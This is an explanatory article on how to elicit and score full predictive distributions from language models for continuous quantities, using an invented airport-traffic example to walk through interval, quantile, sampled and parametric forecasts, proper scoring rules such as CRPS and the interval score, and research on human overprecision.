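# Eliciting full predictive distributions from language models for continuous quantities

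## What is a predictive distribution, and how can a language model be asked for one?

A predictive distribution assigns probability across the possible values of an unknown number. A weather service that forecasts 14 degrees for tomorrow has given a point estimate, a single value. If it adds a 10% chance of less than 11 degrees and a 10% chance of more than 18, it has described part of a predictive distribution. Gneiting and Katzfuss, in *Probabilistic Forecasting* (2014), similarly define a probabilistic forecast as a distribution over future quantities or events. Large language models can also produce such distributions, and sometimes give part of one without being asked. Qin and Andriushchenko (2026), in *QuantSightBench*, a benchmark of numerical forecasts, report that models like GPT-5.1 answer a question about Montreal's population in 2027 with a range.

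Meteorologists, the Bank of England in its quarterly inflation report, and risk managers forecasting the value of a portfolio all use predictive distributions (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007, *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*). Statisticians want them as priors, which describe what someone believes about a quantity before seeing new data. Priors traditionally come from structured interviews with experts, which are slow and expensive, and Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) tested language models as a substitute in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*. Analysts also need distributions when, for example, they estimate the size of a young company's market, because a central estimate is of little use without some idea of how far off it could be (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025, *OPENESTIMATE*).

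The example from here on is an invented question about how many million passengers an airport will handle next year. Suppose the best guess is 40 and the terminal has room for 45. A planner can't tell from the guess alone whether traffic above 45 is a remote possibility or a one-in-four chance, and those call for different budgets.

The spread also determines how much weight a forecast gets when it is combined with other evidence. Suppose a forecaster's distribution has a mean of 41 and a standard deviation of 7.5, and an independent estimate of 50 has the same standard deviation. If both distributions are normal, Bayes' rule weights each figure by the inverse of its squared standard deviation, so the combined estimate is 45.5. If the forecaster had instead claimed a standard deviation of 2.5, the new estimate's weight would fall from a half to a tenth, and the combined estimate would be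 41.9.

### The basic terms

The cumulative distribution function (CDF) gives the probability that the quantity is at most *x*, for each value *x*. If the forecaster assigns a 75% probability to 45 million passengers or fewer, the CDF at 45 million is 0.75. Quantiles invert the CDF by mapping a probability to a value, so the 0.75 quantile, or 75th percentile, is 45 million. The 0.5 quantile is the median.

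A prediction interval is a range meant to contain the true value with a stated probability, called its nominal level. If the 5th percentile is 30 and the 95th is 55, then 30 to 55 is a 90% prediction interval, with 5% of the probability on each side.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often things turn out true. One airport cannot reveal it. A forecaster who gives 90% intervals for 200 questions and captures the truth in 180 of them has a coverage of 90%, as promised; with 120 captured, coverage is 60% and the intervals are too narrow. (The best of the eleven models that Qin and Andriushchenko tested reached 79.1% with nominal 90% intervals.)

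Sharpness is how narrow a distribution is. An interval of 35 to 45 million is sharper than one of 30 to 55 million because it is 10 million wide instead of 25 million. Gneiting and colleagues describe sharpness as a property of the forecasts only, whereas calibration is a joint property of the forecasts and the outcomes.

A simulation by Gneiting and colleagues shows why a forecaster needs both calibration and sharpness. In each round, a computer draws a number μ from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then draws the outcome from a bell curve with mean μ and the same standard deviation. One forecaster sees μ and forecasts the second curve. Another ignores μ and always forecasts the long-run distribution of outcomes, a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 2. Both are calibrated, in that 90% intervals from either one contain the outcome 90% of the time. But the first forecaster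 is sharper, with 90% intervals about 3.3 units wide, compared with about 4.7 for the second. Gneiting and colleagues therefore argue that forecasters should aim to be as sharp as possible subject to calibration. Scoring rules combine the two properties into a single number.

### Four ways of asking

A short answer cannot give a probability for every possible value, so in each format the model gives a few numbers and leaves the rest of the distribution unspecified. Here are four invented answers to the airport question.

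| Format | Answer, in millions of passengers | What the answer leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% interval | 30 to 55 | The shape inside the interval, and how the other 10% divides between the two sides |
| Quantiles at 5, 25, 50, 75 and 95% | 30, 36, 40, 45, 55 | Values between the quantiles, and how far the tails reach |
| Mean and standard deviation | 41 and 7.5 | The whole shape |
| Five separate answers to the plain question | 38, 40, 40, 41, 43 | Nearly everything outside 38 to 43 |

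The quantiles give the most detail. They show a lopsided distribution, with the 95th percentile 15 above the median and the 5th only 10 below it. Getting a probability for any other value requires interpolation. For example, linear interpolation between 40 and 45 gives a 60% chance of 42 or fewer.

The mean and standard deviation specify a full distribution only once someone chooses its shape. A normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 41 and standard deviation 7.5 has a 90% interval of roughly 28.7 to 53.3. With the same mean and standard deviation, a lognormal distribution, which has a longer upper tail and cannot go below zero, has a 90% interval of roughly 29.9 to 54.4 and a median of 40.3. This lognormal distribution is almost the same as the one the five quantiles describe, so the first three answers in the table are compatible.

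The fourth looks odd beside the others. According to the quantiles, a random draw has a 50% chance of landing between 36 and 45. Five independent draws would all land there only about once in 32 tries, and the five answers in the table span an even narrower range.

### How a model writes a number

A language model writes text in tokens, which are short chunks of characters. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Software then picks one and adds it to the text, which becomes the model's input for the next step. The number of steps needed to write a number depends on the model. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) counts "10" as one token in Llama 3 and two in Gemma and Qwen. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) says that OpenAI's recent open models and the newer Llamas have a single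 token for every number of up to three digits.

When a model writes a number digit by digit, the probability of the number is the product of the probabilities of each digit and of the stop that ends it. If "4" has a probability of 0.6 as the first digit, "1" has 0.3 after "4", and a stop has 0.9 after "41", then 41 has a probability of 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.9, or about 0.16. Requeima, Bronskill and colleagues (2024) point out in *LLM Processes* that without the stop, the product would also include every longer number that begins with the same digits, such as 410 or 4,100. The size of the number may therefore be undecided until the last token. Yet in *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) found much of the answer present before the first digit. They trained small networks on the internal activations of Llama-2-7B,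 an older open model, and the networks recovered the order of magnitude of its answer more than 90% of the time.

Temperature is a setting that flattens or sharpens the token probabilities before the software picks a token. It raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the first digit is "4" with a probability of 0.8 and "3" with a probability of 0.2. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities stay the same. At 0.5 they become 0.94 and 0.06, at 2 they become 0.67 and 0.33, and at 0 the software always picks "4". Changing the temperature setting can therefore change the spread of repeated answers even if nothing about the airport has changed.

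In the first three formats, the model gives a stated distribution, which means it writes out its uncertainty as ordinary text, such as "30 to 55". The fourth row is a sampled ensemble, the set of numbers from asking the same question many times. It has only five samples, whereas Requeima and colleagues usually took 50 per prediction and Piskorz and colleagues took 100. The ensemble's spread measures how much the answer varies from call to call, which need not match how far the answer may be from the truth. If a model replied 40 every time, the ensemble would have no spread, but the answer could still be wrong by 15 million.

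A language model can describe a distribution correctly and still fail to sample from it. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to answer A with a probability of 70% and B with a probability of 30%. In 200 separate calls at a temperature of 1, it answered A every time. When they asked for the distribution in a single call, it gave 0.70 and 0.30. On some of their tasks, the leading option was over a million times as probable as the runner-up. Turning a gap of that size into a 70/30 split would require a temperature near 17, but OpenAI's interface allows a maximum of 2.

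The correct description is not very impressive, because the prompt contained the proportions. The failure to sample is more informative, and it also occurred when the prompt gave none. When Jang and colleagues had the model play survey respondents with given demographic traits, it gave the same answer in all 50 repeated calls for 57% of respondent-question pairs.

These were mostly choices among categories, so they do not show how a model's estimates of airport traffic would vary. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) reports that models are biased with numbers too. When prompted for a uniform draw, they return 7, 42 and values near the middle too often.

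Using separate calls also affects the results. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) reports that a model does better when asked for a batch of random numbers in one reply than when asked for one per call, and attributes this to the model conditioning on the numbers it has already written.

When a model is asked to "give five guesses for the airport", the fifth guess can depend on the first four. The reasoning in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* implies that this makes the reply closer to a stated distribution than to an ensemble.

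Users of the newest commercial models have little control over any of this. In *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI tells developers to remove the temperature setting and the request for token probabilities when they call GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's *Migration guide* says that Claude Opus 5 returns an error for any temperature other than the default. Developers can still call these models repeatedly and collect the answers, but only at the temperature the company has chosen.

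### Three things that "uncertainty" can mean

If someone asks a model for the airport's passenger numbers "with uncertainty" and gets back a range, that range could describe at least three different things.

The first is uncertainty about one true value. The airport will handle a definite number of passengers next year, and the range 30 to 55 expresses how unsure the forecaster is about that number. The forecaster may not know facts that somebody could look up, such as the airlines' schedules, and nobody can foresee some events, such as a strike. A predictive distribution for the airport has to account for both.

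Another is variation among individuals in a population. The question refers to "an airport", which a model could interpret as airports in general. Annual traffic at large airports might range from 5 to 80 million passengers. That range could be accurate but useless to the planner.

The third is the sampling error of a survey. Suppose the airport estimates its annual traffic from a sample of days instead of counting everyone, and publishes 40 million with a margin of 1 million either way. A model that answers "39 to 41" may have reproduced that kind of margin, which depends on the number of days sampled and doesn't measure uncertainty about next year's traffic.

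One of these misreadings tends to make the ranges too wide and the other too narrow. A vague prompt can therefore make a model look underconfident or overconfident when it has only answered a different question.

Renda and colleagues guarded against the first misreading. Their questions concern averages and proportions in groups of people or companies, and all three of their prompt formats ask for uncertainty about the population figure, "not the variation across individual observations". One example in the prompts gives the average height of men in a country a mean of 175 cm and a standard deviation of 2.5 cm. The standard deviation of individual men's heights is around 7 cm, so a model that confused the two would give a range almost three times too wide. The distinction is hard to maintain even after spelling it out. In another example, on the average revenue of small businesses, they justify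 the large standard deviation by "variation across industries", which sounds like differences between businesses.

In the prompt they print, Hobor and colleagues ask what percentage of people from Germany are extremely high in conscientiousness, a personality trait, and request "a 95% confidence interval". This wording invites a model to give a survey's margin of error, because a confidence interval usually expresses sampling error. It comes from a procedure that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated samples. With 500 respondents and a share of 20%, the margin is about 3.5 points either way, regardless of how much the model knows about Germans. Hobor and colleagues instead analysed the answers as credible intervals, ranges that should contain the true value with a probability of 95% given what the model knows.

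Their models' intervals were far too narrow, and the wording may have contributed. It is probably not the whole explanation, because the models in *QuantSightBench* also did poorly on questions with no obvious connection to a survey, such as the size of the silver supply deficit in 2025.

A safer prompt would name the airport and the year, and say that the operator will publish one final count. It would then ask for the values, in millions of passengers, that this count has a 5% and a 95% chance of falling below. The unit is also worth stating. Renda and colleagues dropped Llama 3.1 8B from their main analysis because it misread units, which made its average error orders of magnitude larger than the other models'.

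## How is a predicted distribution scored once the answer is known?

Suppose the airport reports 58 million passengers, so the 90% interval of 30 to 55 million has missed. Measuring coverage over many questions would count such misses, but coverage is easy to game. Qin and Andriushchenko point out that an interval from minus infinity to plus infinity always contains the truth. A forecaster can even get exactly 90% coverage with useless intervals, by giving infinitely wide ones for nine questions in ten and an absurd one, such as 2 to 3 passengers, for the tenth.

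Checking average width as well as coverage does not fully solve this. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, simulated a series whose volatility changes from step to step, and compared ways of making 95% intervals for the next value. One method used the true 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles, and its intervals averaged 4.00 units wide. Another minimised the average width subject to 95% coverage, and got it down to 3.79 by shrinking the interval to a single point whenever the series was most volatile, which is when a user would most want a wide one. Both methods had coverage of about 95%, so anyone who looked only at coverage and width would pick the wrong one. On the interval score, explained below, where lower is better, the true percentiles score 9.55 and the other method 10.64.

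### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule takes a forecast and an outcome and returns a number. In this section lower numbers are always better (Gneiting and Raftery use the opposite sign). Write *S*(*F*, *y*) for the score of forecast *F* when the outcome is *y*. The rule is proper if a forecaster who believes that the outcome follows a distribution *G* gets the best expected score by reporting *G*:

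$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim G}\,S(G,y)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim G}\,S(F,y)\quad\text{for every }F.$$

It is strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score.

Statisticians usually present propriety as an incentive to be honest. It also matters for a language model that has no stake in its score, because if outcomes follow *G*, no other forecast can average a better score than *G* over enough questions. An improper rule doesn't guarantee this, so a researcher who uses one may rank a bad forecaster above a good one.

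A weather example in Gneiting and Raftery shows how badly an improper scoring rule can mislead. They had 16,015 forecasts of air pressure, each consisting of five computer simulations. The errors were about 1.55 times as large as the spread of the simulations suggested, so the forecasts needed widening. They put a normal distribution around the average of each five and looked for the best factor by which to multiply its standard deviation. The best factor was 1.62 under CRPS and 2.41 under the log score, both of which are proper rules. They also tried the "linear score", which is the height of the forecast's density curve at the outcome, or the log score without the logarithm. This rule is improper, and its best factor was 0.05, which would have narrowed the spread by 95% when it was already too small.

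### Pinball loss: scoring one quantile

Suppose a forecaster states *q* as the quantile at level *τ*. The pinball loss is

$$\rho_\tau(y,q)=\begin{cases}\tau\,(y-q) & \text{if } y\ge q,\\ (1-\tau)\,(q-y) & \text{if } y<q.\end{cases}$$

For the 95th percentile, the loss increases by 0.95 for each million by which the true value exceeds *q*, and by 0.05 for each million by which it falls short. The weights are unequal because the true value should rarely exceed a 95th percentile. For the median, both weights are 0.5, so the loss is half the absolute error.

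To see why the true quantile minimises the expected loss, raise *q* by a tiny amount. If the truth lies above *q*, which has probability 1 − *F*(*q*), the loss falls at a rate of *τ*. If it lies below, which has probability *F*(*q*), the loss rises at a rate of 1 − *τ*. The expected loss therefore changes at the rate

$$-\tau\,(1-F(q))+(1-\tau)\,F(q)=F(q)-\tau.$$

This is negative when *F*(*q*) is less than *τ*, zero when they are equal, and positive when *F*(*q*) is greater. So the expected loss is lowest where the CDF equals *τ*, which is the definition of the quantile. For example, suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 75% chance of 45 million passengers or fewer, but states 45 million as the 95th percentile. Since 0.75 − 0.95 is negative, stating a higher number would reduce the expected loss.

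Bassett and Koenker (1978), in *Regression Quantiles*, used the same fact to build a regression that predicts quantiles instead of averages. Gneiting and Raftery prove that the loss belongs to a larger family of proper scores for quantiles.

With an outcome of 58, the five quantiles in the airport example have these losses:

| Level | Stated quantile | Distance to 58 | Pinball loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
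| 5% | 30 | 28 | 1.4 |
| 25% | 36 | 22 | 5.5 |
| 50% | 40 | 18 | 9 |
| 75% | 45 | 13 | 9.75 |
| 95% | 55 | 3 | 2.85 |

The 5th percentile was furthest from the truth but has the smallest loss. This is appropriate because a 5th percentile is supposed to be well below most outcomes.

### The interval score

For an interval from *l* to *u* with a nominal level of 1 − *α* (so *α* is 0.1 for a 90% interval), the interval score is the width plus a penalty for a miss:

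$$\mathrm{IS}_\alpha=(u-l)+\frac{2}{\alpha}\,(l-y)\,\mathbf 1\{y<l\}+\frac{2}{\alpha}\,(y-u)\,\mathbf 1\{y>u\}.$$

The symbol **1**{…} equals 1 if the condition in the braces holds and 0 otherwise. Gneiting and Raftery trace the score to Dunsmore (1968) and Winkler (1972), and some researchers call it the Winkler score.

The airport interval is 25 wide and missed the outcome by 3. At a 90% level, each unit of a miss adds 20 to the score, so the score is 25 + 60 = 85. For a 50% interval, each unit would add only 4. If the outcome had been anywhere between 30 and 55, the score would have been 25.

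The multiplier 2/*α* may look arbitrary, but it follows from the pinball loss. The ends of a central 90% interval are the 5th and 95th percentiles. If the truth falls inside, their two losses are (*α*/2)(*y* − *l*) and (*α*/2)(*u* − *y*), which add up to *α*/2 times the width. If it falls above *u*, the sum is

$$\frac{\alpha}{2}(y-l)+\Big(1-\frac{\alpha}{2}\Big)(y-u)=\frac{\alpha}{2}(u-l)+(y-u),$$

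and a miss below *l* works the same way. Multiplying by 2/*α* gives the interval score in every case. The check for the airport is 20 × (1.4 + 2.85) = 85. Since the interval score is a multiple of two proper losses, it is proper too, and a forecaster minimises it by stating the true 5th and 95th percentiles.

This also means the interval score assumes a central interval. A model asked for "a 90% interval" might reasonably leave 2% below and 8% above, and the score would then penalize it even if its coverage were exactly 90%.

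### CRPS: scoring the whole distribution

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) compares the entire CDF with the outcome:

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F(x)-\mathbf 1\{x\ge y\}\big)^2\,dx.$$

CRPS is usually credited to Matheson and Winkler's 1976 paper, *Scoring Rules for Continuous Probability Distributions*. The formula treats the forecast as a series of yes-or-no predictions about whether the outcome will be at or below each threshold *x*. The forecaster gave a 75% chance that traffic would be at or below 45 million. Traffic was higher, so the squared error at that threshold is 0.75², or about 0.56. CRPS adds up these squared errors over all thresholds.

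The score is in the units of the quantity, here millions of passengers, and equals the absolute error if the forecast is a single number. An answer of just "40" would score 18. A point estimate can therefore be compared with a full distribution.

CRPS is also twice the pinball loss, integrated over all quantile levels. To show this, split the integral at the outcome. Below *y* the integrand is *F*(*x*)², and above it is (1 − *F*(*x*))². Each square is itself an integral over levels:

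$$F(x)^2=\int_0^{F(x)}2\tau\,d\tau,\qquad (1-F(x))^2=\int_{F(x)}^{1}2(1-\tau)\,d\tau.$$

Now swap the order, and for each level *τ* ask which thresholds *x* contribute. Below the outcome, they are the ones between the quantile $q_\tau$ and *y*, a stretch of length $y-q_\tau$ if the quantile is below the outcome and zero otherwise. Above the outcome, the stretch has length $q_\tau-y$ if the quantile is above it. So each level contributes either $2\tau(y-q_\tau)$ or $2(1-\tau)(q_\tau-y)$, which is twice its pinball loss:

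$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)=2\int_0^1\rho_\tau(y,q_\tau)\,d\tau.$$

If the forecast is a normal distribution with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, the integral has a closed form. With *z* = (*y* − *μ*)/*σ*, and with *φ* and Φ for the density and CDF of the standard normal distribution,

$$\mathrm{CRPS}=\sigma\left[z\,(2\Phi(z)-1)+2\varphi(z)-\frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi}}\right].$$

The third airport answer, with a mean of 41 and a standard deviation of 7.5, has *z* = 2.27 and a CRPS of about 12.8.

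### Why five quantiles only approximate CRPS

A model that states five quantiles doesn't give a value for every level, so the integral has to be approximated, usually as twice the mean pinball loss over the available levels. *SPECTRA* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses this approximation to evaluate energy forecasts. For the airport, it gives 2 × 28.5/5 = 11.4.

Most of the 11.4's apparent advantage over the normal distribution's 12.8 comes from approximating the score with five quantiles. The normal distribution gets 11.5 when the same five quantiles are read off it and scored the same way. The approximation is too low here partly because it weights the quantiles equally although their levels are unevenly spaced. The 5th and 95th percentiles, which have the smallest losses in this case, get two fifths of the weight, but only 30% of all levels are closer to one of them than to another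 stated quantile. Weighting each quantile by the share of levels closest to it raises the normal distribution's approximate score to 12.5, which is closer to 12.8.

No weighting can fix the other problem, the missing tails. Two forecasters who reported the same quantiles, up to a 95th percentile of 55, would get the same score even if only one of them thought 70 was possible.

Epidemiologists have used finer grids of quantiles. In *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020) describe the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, a public collection of forecasts that asked each team for 23 quantiles. They combine the median and 11 intervals into a "weighted interval score", which they show equals twice the mean pinball loss. In their example, the score is nearly indistinguishable from CRPS except for outcomes in the extreme upper tail. Even with only five quantiles,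 the score is proper for those quantiles. It allows a fair comparison between two models that gave quantiles at the same levels, but not between one model's quantiles and another's full distribution.

### Scoring a set of samples

A sampled ensemble has no stated CDF at all. Fortunately CRPS has an equivalent form that needs only draws from the forecast, as Gneiting and Raftery explain:

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)=\mathbb E|X-y|-\tfrac12\,\mathbb E|X-X'|,$$

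where *X* and *X*′ are independent draws from *F*. The estimate from *N* samples is the mean distance to the truth minus half the mean distance between samples:

$$\frac1N\sum_{k}|x_k-y|-\frac{1}{2N^2}\sum_{k}\sum_{l}|x_k-x_l|.$$

The second term gives credit for spread. Without it, the best strategy would be to predict the median every time. *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2026) uses the formula with its sign reversed as a training reward.

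The five airport answers (38, 40, 40, 41 and 43) are on average 17.6 away from 58. The mean distance over all 25 ordered pairs is 1.76. Subtracting half of that from 17.6 gives a CRPS of about 16.7, which is not much better than the 18 for a single answer of 40.

However, 5 of the 25 pairs match a sample with itself and contribute a distance of zero, so the formula understates the spread. Roberts (2026), in *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods that minimize an (un)fair score*, notes that this biases the uncorrected estimate in favour of overconfident forecasts. If a model draws its samples from exactly the right distribution, its average score is too high by a fraction 1/*N*, which is 20% for five samples and 2% for fifty. The score of a model that gives the same number every time is not inflated in this way. The usual correction leaves out the self-pairs and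 divides by 2*N*(*N* − 1) instead of 2*N*². The airport ensemble then scores 17.6 − 1.1 = 16.5.

The correction assumes independent samples. Separate calls to a model satisfy this, but five guesses in one reply do not. If the model spaces the guesses out, the mean distance between them will be larger than for independent draws, and the score will look too good. Roberts shows that this dependence distorts the corrected estimate more than the uncorrected one.

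The corrected CRPS has another flaw, which could matter for models that tend to repeat themselves. Suppose the outcome is 40 and the five answers are 40, 40, 40, 40 and 400. The mean distance to the truth is 72, and half the corrected mean distance between samples is also 72, so the corrected CRPS is 0, a perfect score. *AIFS-CRPS* (2024), which describes a weather model trained on this kind of score, points out that when all samples but one equal the outcome, the last one can take any value without changing the score. The uncorrected formula gives these five answers a score of 14.4, and the paper's remedy is to blend a little of it into the corrected one.

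### One outcome is not enough

The table gives the scores for an outcome of 58 and for an unsurprising one of 41.

| Answer | Score | Outcome of 58 | Outcome of 41 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% interval, 30 to 55 | Interval score | 85 | 25 |
| Five quantiles | Twice the mean pinball loss | 11.4 | 1.6 |
| Normal, mean 41, standard deviation 7.5 | CRPS | 12.8 | 1.8 |
| Five samples | CRPS (corrected) | 16.7 (16.5) | 0.5 (0.3) |

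The interval score isn't directly comparable with the others, so the 85 doesn't mean that the interval was the worst answer. CRPS can compare the normal distribution with the samples, and which one scores better depends on the outcome. When traffic is close to the best guess, the tightly bunched samples score much better.

Properness concerns average scores. If outcomes followed the normal distribution in the table, that answer would have an average CRPS of about 4.2, compared with about 5.3 for the five samples, but it may take many questions for the difference to show up reliably. Every model also has to answer the same questions. Gneiting and Raftery warn that otherwise a better score may just reflect easier questions.

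### The log score, and how much a bad miss should cost

The log score is the negative logarithm of the forecast's density at the outcome:

$$\mathrm{LogS}(f,y)=-\ln f(y).$$

The logarithmic score, which Gneiting and Raftery credit to Good in 1952, is strictly proper. It is also "local", meaning that it depends only on the density the forecast gives the actual outcome, so a forecast gets no credit for placing probability nearby. Computing it requires a density, which an interval, a few quantiles or five samples do not provide. If the forecast gives the outcome a density of zero, the score is infinite.

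CRPS penalizes outcomes far in the tails less severely than the log score does. Suppose two forecasters both state a normal distribution with a mean of 41 million, the first with a standard deviation of 7.5 million and the second with 2.5 million. The second forecaster thus assigns a probability of about 1 in 200 billion to an outcome of 58 million or more. If the outcome is 58 million, the second forecaster's CRPS is 15.6, only about a fifth worse than the first's 12.8, while their log scores are 25.0 and 5.5. Each further million adds about 1 to both forecasters' CRPS, as it would to an absolute error.

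*Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022), which documents a widely used scoring package, likewise describes CRPS as sometimes quite lenient towards extreme mispredictions. This is probably why the log score favored wider distributions than CRPS did in the air pressure data, since a few bad misses affect the log score much more.

A lenient score can be reasonable, though. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts of a count that turns out to be 190. The first has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 31, and the second has a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 26.8. The first gets the better log score, because its heavier tail made 190 slightly less implausible. The second gets the better weighted interval score, 87.8 against 103.9, where lower is better. If the count were hospital beds needed, a planner preparing for the 95th percentile would have had 118 beds with the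 first forecast and 128 with the second, which is still too few but closer to the need. However, Bracher and colleagues suggest the log score where a single misguided forecast would have severe consequences.

The leniency of CRPS is a drawback when measuring overprecision in language models. A model with good central estimates can get a respectable CRPS even if its distributions are far too narrow, so it makes sense to report coverage as well.

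### Questions on different scales

A benchmark may ask about airport traffic, interest rates and the price of silver. Pinball loss, interval score and CRPS are all in the units of the question, so questions with large numbers dominate a simple average. If the airport question were in passengers instead of millions of passengers, its interval score would be 85 million instead of 85.

Scores also depend on the size of the quantity, even when the units are the same. In *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023) analysed forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths in 32 European locations. For cases two weeks ahead, the weighted interval score grew roughly as the median forecast to the power 0.88, so a forecast ten times as large had a score about 7.5 times as high.

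One solution is to take logarithms of both the forecast and the outcome before scoring. Qin and Andriushchenko do this with the interval score. The airport interval then scores ln(55/30) + 20 × ln(58/55), or about 1.67, whatever the units. An invented interest rate interval of 3% to 5%, with an outcome of 5.5%, scores 12 on the original scale, much better than the airport's 85. On the log scale it scores 2.42, worse than the airport's 1.67, because it missed by 10% of its upper bound and the airport interval missed by only about 5%.

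Scoring on a log scale is still proper, because quantiles survive any strictly increasing transformation. If there is a 95% chance that traffic is at most 55, there is a 95% chance that its logarithm is at most ln 55. The true quantile therefore minimises the pinball loss on either scale, and the same goes for the interval score and CRPS. (Means do not survive in this way. The logarithm of the mean is generally not the mean of the logarithm.)

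Taking the logarithm of the scores, instead of the forecasts and outcomes, gives an improper rule. In a simulation by Bosse and colleagues, overconfident models did best under it. Zero has no logarithm, so Bosse and colleagues first add a constant, usually 1, to every value. The choice of constant affects the scores, and with a very small one, the smallest locations got the most weight.

Both scales are legitimate, but they can rank forecasts differently. When Bosse and colleagues rescored the European forecasts on a log scale, the ranking of the models changed, although the combined forecast stayed on top. Missing an upswing while case numbers were low counted more, and overshooting a peak counted less. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) gives an example in which a cubic transformation reverses the CRPS ranking of two forecasts even for a single question. The log score doesn't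 have this problem, because a transformation multiplies both forecasts' densities at the outcome by the same factor, so the difference between their log scores stays the same.

The other common solution is to divide by the score of a baseline. Renda and colleagues divide a model's CRPS by that of a simple statistical estimate from five data points, so a ratio below 1 means that the model did better than the estimate. Ratios are easy to read, but Gneiting and Raftery show that scores standardised against a reference forecast are generally improper.

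Dividing a forecast's score by a baseline's score on the same question can reward misreporting. Suppose traffic is equally likely to be 40 or 60, and the baseline will score 2 if it is 40 and 10 if it is 60. Dividing by the baseline makes errors count five times as much when the outcome is 40. A forecaster who wants the lowest expected ratio should therefore claim an 83% chance of 40 instead of the true 50%. If the researcher averages scores over many questions before dividing, one outcome barely changes the denominator and the incentive nearly disappears. Renda and colleagues average the baseline first, and Bosse and colleagues call such ratios established practice and largely unproblematic. But averaging first lets large quantities dominate again within each group of questions.

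### The probability integral transform

A score can show that one model is better than another without showing what is wrong with either. A more direct check of calibration is to evaluate the forecast's CDF at the outcome. The result, *F*(*y*), is the probability integral transform, or PIT. For the airport's normal distribution it is 0.988, meaning the forecaster gave a 98.8% chance to traffic of 58 million or less.

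A single PIT value is weak evidence, so the check uses a histogram of the values from many questions. If the forecasts are right, 10% of the values should fall below 0.1, another 10% between 0.1 and 0.2, and so on, so the histogram should be flat. If the distributions are too narrow, too many outcomes land in the tails and the histogram is U-shaped. If they are too wide, it has a hump in the middle. A slope means the forecasts are consistently too high or too low.

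Stated quantiles allow a coarser version. The five levels in the airport example divide the number line into six bins, which should contain 5%, 20%, 25%, 25%, 20% and 5% of the outcomes. Over 200 questions, that is 10, 40, 50, 50, 40 and 10. If a model had 10 outcomes in the lowest bin and 50 in the highest, its 90% interval would cover only 70% of outcomes, and the bin counts would show that the excess misses were on the high side. For a sampled ensemble, researchers can instead use the rank of the truth among the samples. With five independent samples from the right distribution, the truth is equally likely to take any of the six possible ranks. Models that repeat the same number create ties, which researchers can break at random.

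An ideal forecaster produces a flat histogram, but a flawed one can too. Gneiting and colleagues show this by adding two more forecasters to their simulation with the hidden number μ. One, based on an example by the meteorologist Thomas Hamill, is always wrong. The forecast is half a unit too high a third of the time, half a unit too low another third, and otherwise centred correctly but too wide. These errors almost cancel, so the histogram looks flat. It also looks flat for the forecaster who ignores μ, but CRPS separates that forecaster, whose expected score is about 0.80, from the one who uses μ, whose expected score is about 0.56.

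## Why are people's intervals too narrow, and does the way of asking change them?

Psychologists and decision analysts long ago asked people for predictive distributions in many of the formats now used with language models. People's distributions are usually too narrow. Researchers call this overprecision, to distinguish it from other kinds of overconfidence, such as believing that one is better than average.

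Alpert and Raiffa started this line of research with *A progress report on the training of probability assessors*, which circulated as a draft in 1969. They asked Harvard Business School students, who all knew the basics of decision analysis, for five quantiles of quantities like the number of eggs produced in a year. Everyone gave the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, but the two outer values differed between subgroups. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976) list the results in *Calibration of Probabilities*, a review of the early research. For students who gave the 1st and 99th percentiles, 46% of the true values fell outside that range, when only 2% should have. For those who gave the 0.1st and 99.9th, 40% fell outside, when only 0.2% should have. A third subgroup gave the "minimum possible" and "maximum possible" values, and 47% of the true values fell outside them.

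Alpert and Raiffa then tried training further groups, who answered ten questions, got a detailed report on their results, were urged to spread out their extreme values, and answered ten more. In the two groups drawn only from the business school, coverage of the 98% intervals rose from 61% to 77%, and coverage of the 50% intervals rose from 33% to 44%. Even after training, the 98% intervals missed more than ten times as often as they should have.

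Other researchers got similar results, and Lichtenstein and colleagues conclude that 20 to 50% of true values typically fall outside 98% intervals. In two of the studies they describe, intervals were too narrow even when people had help. Hession and McCarthy urged 37 graduate students to check that their 50% intervals captured half the probability. Most of those who then adjusted their intervals made them narrower, and the final intervals contained 25% of the true values. Brown gave people extensive historical data with each question, such as eight years of consumer prices. Their 98% intervals still missed 42% of the true values, although on 11 of the 14 questions they could have avoided every miss by using the historical minimum and maximum as endpoints.

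Weather forecasters are the main exception to the finding that people's intervals are too narrow. In two experiments by Murphy and Winkler, forecasters gave 75% intervals for the next day's high temperature, and the temperature fell outside them 27% and 21% of the time, close to the ideal 25%. But in another study, forecasters were badly calibrated about rainfall and about temperatures up to five days ahead. Lichtenstein and colleagues could not tell whether training, experience, the instructions or the choice of quantity explained the good results.

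### Financial executives and the stock market

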